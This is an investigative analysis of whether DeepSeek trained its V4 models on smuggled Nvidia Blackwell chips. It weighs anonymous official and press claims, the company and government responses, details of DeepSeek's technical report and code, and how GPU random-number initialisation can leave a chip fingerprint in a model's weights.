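The reporter knows who an unnamed source is, and usually at least one editor does too, according to the News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports*. So there is little reason to doubt that a senior official made these claims, but the claims could still be false. The Ethical Journalism Network cites the New York Times reporter Judith Miller, who published false information about Iraqi weapons from unnamed sources, some of them in the White House, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

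In June 2025 a senior State Department official, also speaking anonymously, had told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls and was seeking remote access to American chips in data centers there. The official would not say whether the evasion had succeeded (Taipei Times, 2025). The story still included an allegation that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the United States banned their sale to China, which NDTV carried in *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The official who spoke in February 2026 went further by identifying the chips as Blackwells and linking them to the training of a particular model.

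The 2026 statement is more useful than many anonymous claims because the official named a chip generation and a region, details that could turn out to be wrong. The official also made the claim before DeepSeek released V4, so it could not have been tailored to anything found in the model's weights. On its own, though, the statement shows only that a senior government official believed the allegation or wanted others to believe it.

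### Who might have gained

Opponents of chip sales to China most clearly stood to gain from the story. H200 shipments were stalled but could have started at any time, and other restrictions were losing support. A February 12 Reuters story, included in a Hoover Institution list of articles, reported that the trade truce with China had led Washington to shelve important technology curbs. An official who disliked this trend could not easily say so under their own name, particularly when reporters were already asking Beijing about Trump's planned visit at the end of March.

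The administration remained divided. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

Supporters of stricter controls in Congress used the report within a day. Bill Huizenga, the Republican chair of a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee, cited it at the start of a hearing on export enforcement on February 24. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026) says Reuters reported that DeepSeek trained on "illegally smuggled" Blackwells. That went further than the official, who had refused to discuss how DeepSeek got the chips. Reuters wrote that the training "could represent a violation". Huizenga also promoted his anti-smuggling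 bill, the Chip Security Act, and regretted that the Senate had agreed to raise BIS's budget by only 23 percent, when the administration had asked for 77 percent.

The administration as a whole could also have benefited, because many people had concluded after V3 and R1 that the export controls were not working. If V4 was equally impressive, banned chips and copied answers would offer another explanation for its performance. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* described the timing of the leak and the distillation complaints as a hint that DeepSeek was about to release a strong model.

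On the other hand, the statement was embarrassing for the government because it amounted to admitting that a well-known company, already under suspicion, had acquired the chips that the rules were supposed to keep out of China. People are less likely to invent claims that reflect badly on their own side, although an official who wanted stricter enforcement might not have minded. An official could have any of these motives whether the claim was true or false, so they are a reason to look for other evidence rather than to dismiss it.

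### The replies

The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that Beijing opposed "expansive use of export controls" and "politicizing economic, trade, and technological issues". It did not mention DeepSeek or deny that the company had Blackwell chips.

The next day, a Reuters reporter asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs whether the official's account was accurate and whether Chinese firms had any way to use Blackwells without violating the controls. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied, "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned," and added that China had often stated its position on US chip exports. She gave much the same answer when asked later about Anthropic's accusation, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026* (2026).

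This does not amount to an admission. The ministry sometimes issues flat denials. A day later, for example, Mao called an American accusation about nuclear tests "entirely groundless". But at the same briefing she also said she was "not familiar with the specifics" of a Russian claim about Britain and France, which had nothing to do with Chinese conduct. The transcript of that briefing, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026* (2026), contains no further question about DeepSeek.

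Beijing spoke more directly about distillation after the White House officially made the accusation. On April 24 another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the American claims "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). A commentary from a center at Fudan University in Shanghai described the White House memo as part of a new round of technology controls carried out "in the name of distillation", but neither response was about Blackwell chips.

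Nvidia declined to comment, though it had responded to earlier allegations. In June 2025 it answered the State Department official's allegations by saying that DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s, as reported in 3DTested's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*, and in December it called the idea of smuggling "far-fetched". By February it may have learned something that made a denial risky, or it may equally have wanted to avoid contradicting an administration whose permission it needed to sell H200s. It also might not have known whether the allegation was true, since it loses track of many chips once server makers and resellers have sold them on.

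DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. It had also not responded to questions about its chips in June 2025, or to Reuters' request for comment on the OpenAI memo. Because DeepSeek habitually ignores reporters, its silence is little evidence that it used banned chips, though it could have named its hardware if it had nothing to hide.

The Commerce Department did not respond to Reuters' request either, but its assistant secretary for export enforcement, David Peters, testified at Huizenga's hearing the following day. Answering a question about smuggling that referred to the DeepSeek report, he said, "Yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on," Alper reported for Reuters. Peters was speaking on the record, but about smuggling in general. In the exchange that Reuters reported, he neither endorsed nor disputed the claim about DeepSeek.

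### The argument over selling chips to China

Reuters asked two former officials from President Biden's National Security Council for their views. Each took the allegation as true and drew a conclusion about the H200.

The licenses for H200s would forbid buyers to use them for the Chinese military. Chris McGuire said the United States could not expect China's leading AI companies to respect such conditions if they were "brazenly violating" the existing controls. His argument has some force because American inspectors have little access to data centers in China. But it generalizes from one company to a whole industry, and a company with a legal supply would risk losing it by breaking the terms.

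Saif Khan argued that reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed a "massive shortfall" of Chinese-made AI chips, so that H200 approvals would be "a lifeline". Smuggled chips are expensive and risky to buy, and a lab that could get enough good domestic chips would have less reason to buy them. But DeepSeek's engineers might have preferred Blackwells even if Huawei had offered them as many Ascend chips as they wanted, because they had years of experience with Nvidia's chips and software.

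Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for selling advanced American chips to Chinese companies, saying this gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers less incentive to redouble their efforts to catch up. Reuters reported this argument as background and quoted neither of them on DeepSeek. Supporters of the sales could also have used the allegation to argue that if Chinese labs were getting Blackwells anyway, licensed sales of weaker chips would at least bring in revenue and come with conditions. Opponents reply that smuggling supplies far fewer chips than open sales would.

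Part of this dispute was about how good Huawei's products already were. In a December 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) quoted a press report on the White House's reasons for allowing H200 sales. Officials had reportedly found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, the 72-chip Blackwell rack. The comparison is plausible based on the chips' theoretical speeds in 16-bit arithmetic. The CloudMatrix's 384 Ascend 910Cs reach about 0.75 petaFLOPS each, or roughly 290 in total. A GB200 reaches 2.5 petaFLOPS, half its 8-bit speed, so 72 of them reach 180.

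Huawei's system does this with more than five times as many chips. The White House officials could therefore have been right about the system and Khan right about the shortage, because a country can build a few excellent systems and still be unable to make enough of them. If DeepSeek did train V4 on Blackwells, it either could not get enough Ascends or did not want to depend on them for training. Whether H200 sales would slow Huawei down depends more on how many chips Huawei can produce and who would otherwise buy them.

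## Press reports from unnamed sources about smuggled chips

The Information, a subscription news site that covers the technology industry, reported this claim eleven weeks before the official made it, in a December 10, 2025 story titled *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*. Many other outlets summarized the story that month, and some of the details changed in the retelling.

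### The December 2025 report

The Information, citing "six people with knowledge of the matter", reported that DeepSeek had been developing its next major model on "several thousand" Blackwell chips smuggled into China. Buyers reportedly had the servers installed in data centers in countries where Nvidia may sell them, then had them taken apart and imported the pieces into China. According to Bloomberg, the servers were taken apart only after the companies that develop them had inspected the installations. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* places the data centers in Southeast Asia.

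The inspections would explain how sellers could have carried out their checks and still ended up supplying DeepSeek.

What DeepSeek did with the chips is less clear, because "developing" a model could mean early experiments, pretraining or post-training. The story's opening mentions only a "next major model", but in January 2026 The Information identified DeepSeek's next-generation model as V4.

According to The Asia Business Daily's *Brought in Through Indirect Channels as Individual Components*, the sources also said DeepSeek was having trouble applying sparse attention to a larger model. With this technique, a model uses only part of the preceding text to produce each token, which reduces the computation needed for long texts. The Decoder adds that Blackwell has hardware that speeds up sparse attention. That would have given DeepSeek a more specific reason to want the chips. But DeepSeek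 was already using the technique openly, so a source could have made the connection without inside knowledge.

In a paper on its V3.2 model, released on December 2, DeepSeek said it planned to improve later models "by scaling up the pre-training compute", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. That does not indicate which chips it meant to use.

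The Asia Business Daily also reports that DeepSeek had been getting Nvidia chips through indirect channels for two years. Nvidia only announced Blackwell in March 2024, so the first chips DeepSeek got this way must have been older models.

### The preference for eight-chip servers

According to Tom's Hardware, the sources said smugglers and their customers preferred eight-chip servers such as the HGX B200 to the 72-chip GB200 rack because the servers are smaller and easier to move covertly. The Decoder adds that they are easier to maintain. This preference is plausible, since the rack is heavy and needs liquid cooling. Three thousand chips would fill 375 eight-chip servers, and a buyer could start using each server as it arrived.

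The remark became more important in November 2026, when Unemployment Labs matched V4-Flash to chips that come in eight-chip servers, but V4-Pro to chips that come in racks. The smuggling account therefore fits the smaller model better. A preference for eight-chip servers doesn't rule out racks, so DeepSeek may have obtained some of those too. It may also have used racks outside China remotely, which could have been legal. In that case, the six people could have been right about the smuggled chips without knowing about the hardware used for the larger model.

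### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia told several outlets in the same statement that it had seen no "substantiation" of, and received no tips about, "phantom datacenters" built to deceive it and its partners, then taken apart, smuggled and rebuilt elsewhere. "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive," a spokesperson added.

The technology site Gizmodo called this "a very specific denial". Nvidia disputed one method of smuggling but did not claim that DeepSeek had no Blackwell chips, or that none had reached China. The lack of tips is weak evidence against the story, because such a scheme would be designed to get past Nvidia's partners. Nvidia could have tested the story by returning to data centers that had passed inspection and counting the servers, but its statement did not mention any such visits.

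Parts of the story were plausible. In a Florida case described by Fortune (2026), prosecutors alleged that two men had set up a fake real estate company as a front for shipping Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The prosecutors told the court that 400 A100s had reached China this way between October 2024 and January 2025. The case involved older chips and a much simpler front, so it supports the claims about shell companies and transit countries but not the claim that data centers were built for show.

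Nvidia also had a commercial interest in playing down smuggling. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent years insisting there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling while lobbying to sell more chips to China. In November 2026 Nvidia opened an investigation into Huang over a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a large customer in Southeast Asia suspected of smuggling. By then Nvidia had acknowledged that some smuggling takes place, calling it "a drop in the bucket", as quoted in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This doesn't show that the December 2025 statement was false, but it is a reason not to treat Nvidia's lack of evidence as strong evidence against the report.

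### The figure of 2,000 to 2,300 chips

A more precise figure, 2,000 to 2,300 smuggled B100 and B200 chips, comes from PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025). The figure is sometimes dated March 2026, which makes it look like a second report confirming the first.

That article dates from December 2025. It says Trump's approval of H200 sales, announced on December 8, came "last week". It also says the success of DeepSeek's app, which was in early 2025, came "early this year". A search index stored a copy of the page in March 2026, which probably explains the wrong date. Searches in English and Chinese found no separate report from March 2026.

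PhoneArena attributed the number to The Information, but the freely accessible text there gives only "several thousand". The table compares the coverage, including DIGITIMES's *Nvidia says no concrete evidence yet in alleged DeepSeek GPU smuggling case* (2025).

| Outlet | Number of chips | Hardware named | DeepSeek's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information (free text) | "several thousand" | Blackwell | not given |
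| Tom's Hardware | "several thousand" | Blackwell, in servers such as the HGX B200 | not given |
| The Decoder | thousands | Blackwell, in eight-chip servers | not given |
| The Asia Business Daily | thousands | Blackwell | no response |
| DIGITIMES | thousands | Blackwell, in servers such as the HGX B200 | no response |
| PhoneArena | "several thousand", then 2,000 to 2,300 | B100 and B200 | a denial |

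The number could come from the paywalled part of the story. But "several thousand" would be an odd description of 2,000 to 2,300 chips, and the other outlets reported details from that part without mentioning this number.

PhoneArena may have mixed up two stories. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced 32 GB200 racks, which hold about 2,300 Blackwell chips (72 per rack), from an American server maker to an Indonesian telecom company whose client was INF Tech, an AI startup in Shanghai. PC Gamer's summary of the investigation said the servers ended up in China. It also said lawyers had told the Journal that the arrangement complied with US export rules, which makes sense only if the racks stayed in Indonesia and INF Tech used them remotely. The case involved a different company and a different type of Blackwell chip. The similar number suggests a mix-up, but there is no proof that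 PhoneArena took its figure from this case.

The figure also falls within Unemployment Labs' best estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips for training V4-Pro. This only weakly supports the figure, because the estimate's full range is 750 to 6,000.

### The denial attributed to DeepSeek

PhoneArena also wrote that DeepSeek "denies that it is using advanced Blackwell GPUs" and claims to be training its next model on Nvidia's H800 and Huawei's Ascend 910C. PhoneArena did not quote the company, name a spokesperson or say where DeepSeek had made the statement. The Asia Business Daily reported that DeepSeek had not responded to The Information, and DIGITIMES also reported no response.

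DeepSeek could have issued a denial a few days later, but Reuters would have had good reason to mention it in its February 2026 story, in which it reported only that the company did not respond.

PhoneArena may have mistaken background information for a denial. DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, and in August 2025 The Information had reported, citing three people, that DeepSeek would use Huawei chips to train some of its models. PhoneArena was careless about Huawei's chips elsewhere in the article, calling the Ascend 910B China's top AI chip right after mentioning its successor, the 910C.

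A later report also casts some doubt on the claim about Huawei. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, DeepSeek's chief executive told investors in 2026 that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of that year. He may have meant only Huawei's newest chips, in which case DeepSeek could still have been training on 910Cs in 2025. DeepSeek appears to have neither confirmed nor denied the smuggling report.

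### How much weight the reporting can bear

Reporters can learn things that examining a model can't reveal, such as who bought the chips and how they traveled. Six sources is a substantial number for a story like this, but what each one was able to see matters more. A dealer might know that servers went to DeepSeek without knowing what they were used for. An engineer at DeepSeek would know which chips the company was using, but perhaps not how they got there. "Knowledge of the matter" could also describe someone who heard the story from a colleague. By contrast, The Information's January report on V4's release plans described its two sources as having "direct knowledge".

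The Information's other reporting suggests that it had access to people who knew DeepSeek's plans. The January story named the model correctly, but its prediction of a launch "in the coming weeks" was too early. On April 3 the outlet again predicted that V4 would launch within weeks, and the model came out three weeks later. This makes the smuggling report somewhat more credible, but far more people are likely to know a release date than the details of a smuggling operation.

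The number of chips is plausible too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence that smugglers had diverted chips with the computing power of nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Measured by 8-bit speed, 3,000 B200s would equal about 6,750 H100s, or a little over 2 percent of that total. But Epoch AI drew partly on investigative journalism, so its estimate may not be fully independent of stories like this one.

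DIGITIMES cited Bloomberg and Tom's Hardware, which had both cited The Information, so all three rely on the same six people and add no independent evidence.

In November 2026, The Information's *Alice Huang's Companies Invested in DeepSeek, Promising Nvidia Chips* reported, citing three people with direct knowledge, that companies tied to Alice Huang had recently invested in DeepSeek. But DeepSeek first began raising outside capital in April 2026, the month it released V4, so chips promised in such a deal would almost certainly have come too late to train that model.

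How much the official's February statement adds to the December report depends on whether the two had separate sources. The six people cited in December may have included government officials. Suppose, for illustration, that each account was three times as likely to appear if DeepSeek had the chips as if it did not. Someone who started at a probability of 50 percent would move to 75 percent after the first account. A second account would raise that to 90 percent if it were independent, but would leave it at 75 percent if it only repeated the first.

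The official may have known more than The Information reported. Summaries of its story do not mention Inner Mongolia, where the official said the chips probably were. But the official declined to say how DeepSeek had obtained them, even though The Information had already published a route. The official's statement therefore gives some support to the claim that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips in China, but does not support the account of phantom data centers.

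## What DeepSeek and Huawei disclosed when V4 was released

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026, along with its weights and a technical report that did not name the training chips. A few hours later, Huawei said that its chips were used for part of the training of the smaller model, V4-Flash. Some news outlets then reported that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei chips, which went well beyond Huawei's claim.

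V4 came out weeks later than Reuters had predicted, but it is almost certainly the model the official meant, since Reuters and The Information had already called DeepSeek's next model V4. V4 consists of two models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, which DeepSeek trained separately. The official mentioned only one model, so the allegation could be true of either or both.

An attempt to switch chips may have caused part of the delay. The Chinese news site 36Kr, translated in *DeepSeek V4* (2026) by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, attributed V4's lateness partly to moving the training software from Nvidia to Ascend chips and reported a serious training failure in mid-2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* cites press reports from August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a single training run of a planned model, R2, on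 Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training. If these accounts are right, DeepSeek needed Nvidia hardware in the months before The Information reported the smuggling.

### The two models

V4-Pro has more than twice as many weights as V3, and V4-Flash has fewer than half as many. Both are mixture-of-experts models and can handle texts of up to a million tokens. The figures for V4 come from DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

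| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining text | 14.8 trillion tokens | 32 trillion tokens | 33 trillion tokens |
| Training chips DeepSeek named | 2,048 H800s | none | none |

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro was the strongest open model overall and came close to the best closed models in some areas. At its highest effort setting, it scored 93.5 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, against 91.7 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It trailed Gemini on factual recall, scoring 57.9 percent on SimpleQA-Verified against Gemini's 75.6, but the best competing open model in the comparison scored 38.1. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was about three to six months behind the best models. ChinaTalk's writers thought the gap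 was larger.

DeepSeek has since improved on V4's efficiency. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports that the new model's base version (the model after pretraining and before post-training) performs on par with V4-Pro's while using far fewer weights per token. It also predicted unseen text better than V4-Pro's base version in all of DeepSeek's tests.

In the technical report, DeepSeek also writes that it trained more than ten specialist models, in fields such as mathematics and coding, and then had a single model learn from all of them. For tasks without a clear right answer, the model being trained also graded the answers, using written criteria. By this account, DeepSeek's own models did the work that the official said American models had done. This does not refute the distillation charge, because DeepSeek says little about where the example answers and grading criteria came from.

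### Hardware in the technical report

DeepSeek names Nvidia and Huawei chips together in only one place, where it describes a way to reduce the time chips spend waiting for data. The method divides a model's experts into small groups, so that a chip can calculate with one group while the data for the next is being transferred. DeepSeek says it "validated" this on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascend chips. The method made models run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use, and up to 1.96 times as fast in cases such as generating answers for reinforcement learning. These figures are for running a model, so they don't show that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on either company's chips.

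Other passages point more clearly to Nvidia. Training a model, unlike running a finished one, includes a step called the backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. DeepSeek's engineers wanted this step to give exactly the same result every time, so they gave each SM its own space in memory for intermediate results. "SM" is Nvidia's name for the processing units in its chips, and Huawei's chips don't have SMs. DeepSeek also refers to its "GPU cluster" and describes matching its software's results to those of Nvidia's programming tools.

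DeepSeek had therefore written V4 training software for Nvidia chips, and it would have had little reason to describe that software in such detail if it had trained V4 on Ascend. But both Hopper and Blackwell chips have SMs, so these passages don't show which generation DeepSeek used.

The number formats give a slightly more specific hint. DeepSeek trained V4 largely with 8-bit arithmetic, as it had V3, but during post-training it adapted the experts' weights to a 4-bit format. The software rounded each of these weights to 4 bits, converted it back to 8 bits without further loss, and calculated in that format. Any chip that can train in 8 bits can do this. But DeepSeek says that in one part of the attention mechanism, numbers are "multiplied entirely in FP4", the 4-bit format. Blackwell and Huawei's Ascend 950 can do this directly, but Hopper cannot.

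The 4-bit passages fit the allegation but are weak evidence for it. DeepSeek could have tested this feature on a small number of Blackwell chips, or designed it for the Ascend 950 and simulated it on older hardware. It also had a commercial reason to support the format, because many people who download its models run them on newer chips.

V4's design also depends less than V3's on keeping traffic between machines low. DeepSeek removed V3's limit on how many machines each token's data could go to. It reports that sending data to and from the experts takes less time than the experts' calculations, so a chip can do both at once without waiting.

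DeepSeek gives a formula for when this is possible. For each token it sends to an expert, V4-Pro performs 6 × h × d operations and moves 3 × h bytes, where h is the width of the data passed between layers and d is the width inside an expert, 3,072. That is 2 × d, or 6,144, operations per byte. A GB200 doing 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second would therefore need a connection of about 814 gigabytes a second. The links inside a GB200 rack provide 1,800 gigabytes a second, or 900 in each direction. A B200 would need about 730, but its share of an eight-chip server's external connection is only about 100.

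V4-Pro would therefore run particularly well on a GB200 rack. But it would also suit Huawei's large systems, which link hundreds of chips, or a setup that keeps most traffic within one server. DeepSeek attributes the change to a redesign of how it divides work among chips and does not mention new hardware.

For V3, DeepSeek had published the number and type of chips used in training, the hours they ran and the cost. It published none of this for V4. V4's model card lists "N/A" under required hardware, but that entry concerns using the model, not training it. Leaving out the training details would be expected if DeepSeek had used banned chips, but it could also have been protecting trade secrets or avoiding an embarrassing admission that it still depended on Nvidia while China was promoting its own chips.

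A US official had publicly accused DeepSeek of training V4 on banned Blackwell chips, so if DeepSeek had used only its old H800s, it would have had a good reason to say so. That makes its silence somewhat more suspicious. On the other hand, the official had also predicted that DeepSeek would credit Huawei's chips, and the technical report credits them only with that one test.

### The published code

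DeepSeek released the software for its data-transfer method as MegaMoE. It is part of DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's public library for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's computation. The released version uses CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Like the references to SMs, this shows that DeepSeek had optimized V4 for Nvidia chips, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek trained the model on Blackwell.

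Code written specifically for Blackwell would not prove that DeepSeek trained V4 on those chips either. A developer needs only a few chips to write and test such code, and a Chinese company could lawfully rent them abroad. Chipmakers and users also contribute code to public projects. Nvidia, for example, publishes a guide to running V4 on Blackwell, which doesn't show how DeepSeek trained the model. Blackwell code would be stronger evidence if it handled the backward pass, which only training needs, and if DeepSeek's own engineers had written it before V4's pretraining began. Even then, they might have written it for customers who wanted to adapt the model.

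Some Chinese commentators saw the code as a move away from Nvidia. A technology blogger translated by ChinaTalk pointed out that DeepSeek had written much of V4's low-level software in TileLang, a language meant to work on chips from different makers, and had chosen a 4-bit format that isn't specific to Nvidia. The blogger called V4 a model designed for Chinese chips "from top to bottom", but wrote that training still used Nvidia's ecosystem. DeepSeek, however, said it chose TileLang to balance programmers' productivity with the software's speed.

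### Huawei's claims

According to Baptista's Reuters report on the release, Huawei said within hours that its systems based on the Ascend 950 fully supported V4 and that its chips had been used for part of V4-Flash's training. The training claim did not cover the other V4 model.

It became broader as other outlets repeated it:

- The Jakarta Post's *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* (2026) reported that Huawei's chips had done some of "V4's training", without saying that this meant the smaller model.
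- Fortune (2026) attributed the claim to DeepSeek, writing that the company said it had used Ascend chips to train the new model.
- Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* went furthest. It wrote that V4 avoided the Nvidia supply chain "entirely by training on domestic Ascend chips".

Quartz (2026) was more careful, reporting that nobody outside the companies knew how the training was divided between Huawei and Nvidia hardware. ChinaTalk wrote that V4 "probably still relied on Nvidia GPUs" and later stated this as fact, but cited no source. The technical report's details about the backward pass support ChinaTalk's conclusion.

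ChinaTalk, however, did not think DeepSeek had Blackwell chips. It described the company as "stuck using old Hoppers" and argued that DeepSeek had borne the burden of showing that Chinese chips work while other Chinese labs relied on smuggled chips and rented Nvidia hardware abroad. This contradicts the official's account, but ChinaTalk gave no evidence about DeepSeek's hardware and wrote months before anyone published an analysis of V4's weights.

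Huawei's claim could be true even if DeepSeek pretrained both models on Blackwell chips. "Part of" V4-Flash's training might mean a stage of post-training, or only generating answers for reinforcement learning, which is much like ordinary use of a model. So the claim doesn't conflict with the November study, which found traces of Blackwell in V4-Flash. Huawei had a commercial interest in making its role sound large, but the claim is modest enough to be plausible.

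### Early access and support on release day

Chip support for V4 on release day fit Reuters' February report that DeepSeek had given Chinese chipmakers early access to the model but had not offered it to Nvidia or AMD. The market research firm TrendForce reported that several Chinese chipmakers had fully working versions at launch, which only Nvidia had managed in the past. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's own software for running language models did not work well with V4, and SemiAnalysis fixed part of the code itself. AMD's software also worked poorly for the first few days, but improved greatly within a month.

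DeepSeek did not need Nvidia's help before the release because it had already written its own fast code for Nvidia hardware. A lab that had used banned Blackwell chips would also have had a reason to avoid working with Nvidia's engineers, but a wish to support Huawei explains the decision just as well.

Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that Huawei's announcement of support for V4 covered both versions of the Ascend 950, the 950PR and the 950DT. The 950DT, the training version, was not due until the fourth quarter, so the announcement was partly about software for a chip that customers could not yet buy.

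DeepSeek itself made the narrower claim that it had finished adapting V4 for inference on Ascend, according to EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), an article on a Hangzhou government website. Huawei also offered sample code for training on its older Ascend A3 systems. EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* presents this as a way for businesses to fine-tune V4, or train the finished model further for a particular purpose.

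In a footnote to its announcement, which ChinaTalk translated, DeepSeek said that a shortage of advanced chips limited how many requests V4-Pro could handle. It expected to cut the model's price considerably once Huawei shipped Ascend 950 systems in volume later in the year. At launch, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro and $0.28 for V4-Flash. The shortage is more credible because V4-Pro's price was about 12 times as high, though it uses less than four times as many weights per token.

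The shortage is weak evidence against the allegation. Several thousand Blackwell chips could be enough to train a large model but too few to serve millions of users, especially if DeepSeek needed them for its next model. The shortage does suggest that DeepSeek had no large hidden reserve of advanced chips that it could use for its public service.

### Post-training V4-Pro on Ascend chips

A few months after the release, a team in Shenzhen showed that Huawei's chips could handle some training of the larger model. Tom's Hardware, citing the city government via the South China Morning Post, reported that the team had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The team included Huawei and three research institutions, among them the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. The team adjusted all the model's weights, which takes much more memory and computing than the common shortcut, training a small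 add-on.

Tom's Hardware was skeptical, noting that the announcement left out how long the work had taken, how efficiently the chips had run and how they compared with Nvidia's, and that DeepSeek had not commented. It also pointed out that the work did not show that the chips could pretrain a leading model from scratch.

In July, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute answered some of these questions in a technical report, *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers trained DeepSeek's published models further on operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. V4-Pro's average score on four tests in the field rose from 70.2 to 77.3 percent.

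The team measured efficiency as the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into calculations the model actually needs. With publicly available software, V4-Pro reached only 11.67 percent on the Ascend system. The team raised this to 34.22 percent by changing how it divided the model among chips and rewriting some of the slowest code. Before these changes, communication between chips had taken up about half the processing time. Another major problem was that the calculations for V4's sparse attention left much of each chip's arithmetic hardware idle.

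A 910C can do about 0.75 petaFLOPS at 16 bits, and 34.22 percent of that is about 0.26 petaFLOPS of useful work. V3's pretraining took about 3.7 trillion trillion operations and nearly 2.7 million H800 hours, or about 0.38 petaFLOPS per chip. After months of further software development, a 910C therefore did about two-thirds as much useful work as an H800 had done in 2024. With the public software the team started from, it did less than a quarter as much as the H800. The comparison is approximate because the two models and tasks differ.

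The experiment was also far smaller than a pretraining run. To test long-term stability, the team trained V4-Flash rather than V4-Pro, running 800 steps on 128 chips without a failure. Each step used 128 texts of up to 8,192 tokens, so the run covered at most 840 million tokens. DeepSeek had pretrained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, about 38,000 times as many.

The number of chips may also be smaller than it sounds. The researchers list 64 gigabytes of memory for each 910C, half the usual figure for this two-part chip, so they appear to count each half as a chip. In that case, the stability test used 64 complete chips. If the Shenzhen government counted the same way, its "1,000 chips" would be about 500 complete chips.

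Some coverage credited DeepSeek with this work, including the headline of Mugglehead's *DeepSeek reportedly completes major AI training run without Nvidia chips*, although that article describes the Shenzhen team. OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China's AI self-reliance* correctly attributes the work to a research team that includes Huawei. The team started from weights that DeepSeek had already finished and published, so its success is not evidence that DeepSeek used Ascend chips to make them.

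The low starting efficiency helps explain why DeepSeek might have avoided Ascend for pretraining. DeepSeek may have had better private software than the public code the Shenzhen team began with, but it had to pretrain V4-Pro before the team made its improvements. By then, DeepSeek had reportedly failed to train R2 on Huawei's chips.

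## How a chip can leave a trace in a model's weights

DeepSeek's technical report and code point to Nvidia chips but don't show whether they were Hoppers or Blackwells. The published weights can help answer that. PyTorch, a widely used software library for building and training models, creates random starting values on a GPU by dividing the work according to the number of streaming multiprocessors (SMs) in the chip. This division determines where each value ends up in the model. Training then changes the values but doesn't completely erase the original arrangement.

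### From a seed to lists of numbers

The starting weights look random, but a single number, the seed, determines them. Engineers rely on this to repeat experiments, since the same seed and settings should produce the same starting weights. PyTorch's documentation gives one command that sets the seed for a computer's main processor and its GPUs.

Some generators calculate each random number from the one before, so a computer has to work through them in order. On a GPU, PyTorch uses a generator called Philox, which can calculate any number directly:

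random number = Philox(seed, thread, position)

A thread is one of the many small tasks that a GPU runs at the same time. The formula gives each thread its own list of numbers, so no thread has to wait for another. "Position" is the place on that list. The formula also lets an outsider who guesses the seed calculate the same lists later on a different computer.

### How the number of SMs changes the layout

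For a large enough table of weights, PyTorch starts 2,048 threads for each SM, as Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains. Thread 1 fills the first cell of the table, thread 2 the second, and so on. When every thread has written one number, they start another round from the next empty cell, each using the second number on its list. With T threads, thread t therefore writes to cells t, t + T, t + 2T and so on. T depends on the chip:

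| Chips | SMs in use | Threads (SMs × 2,048) |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

The H100 here is the SXM version, used in large AI servers. Chipmakers usually switch off some of a chip's SMs, partly because most large chips have manufacturing flaws. Two products with very similar silicon, such as the B200 and the GB200, can therefore have different numbers of active SMs.

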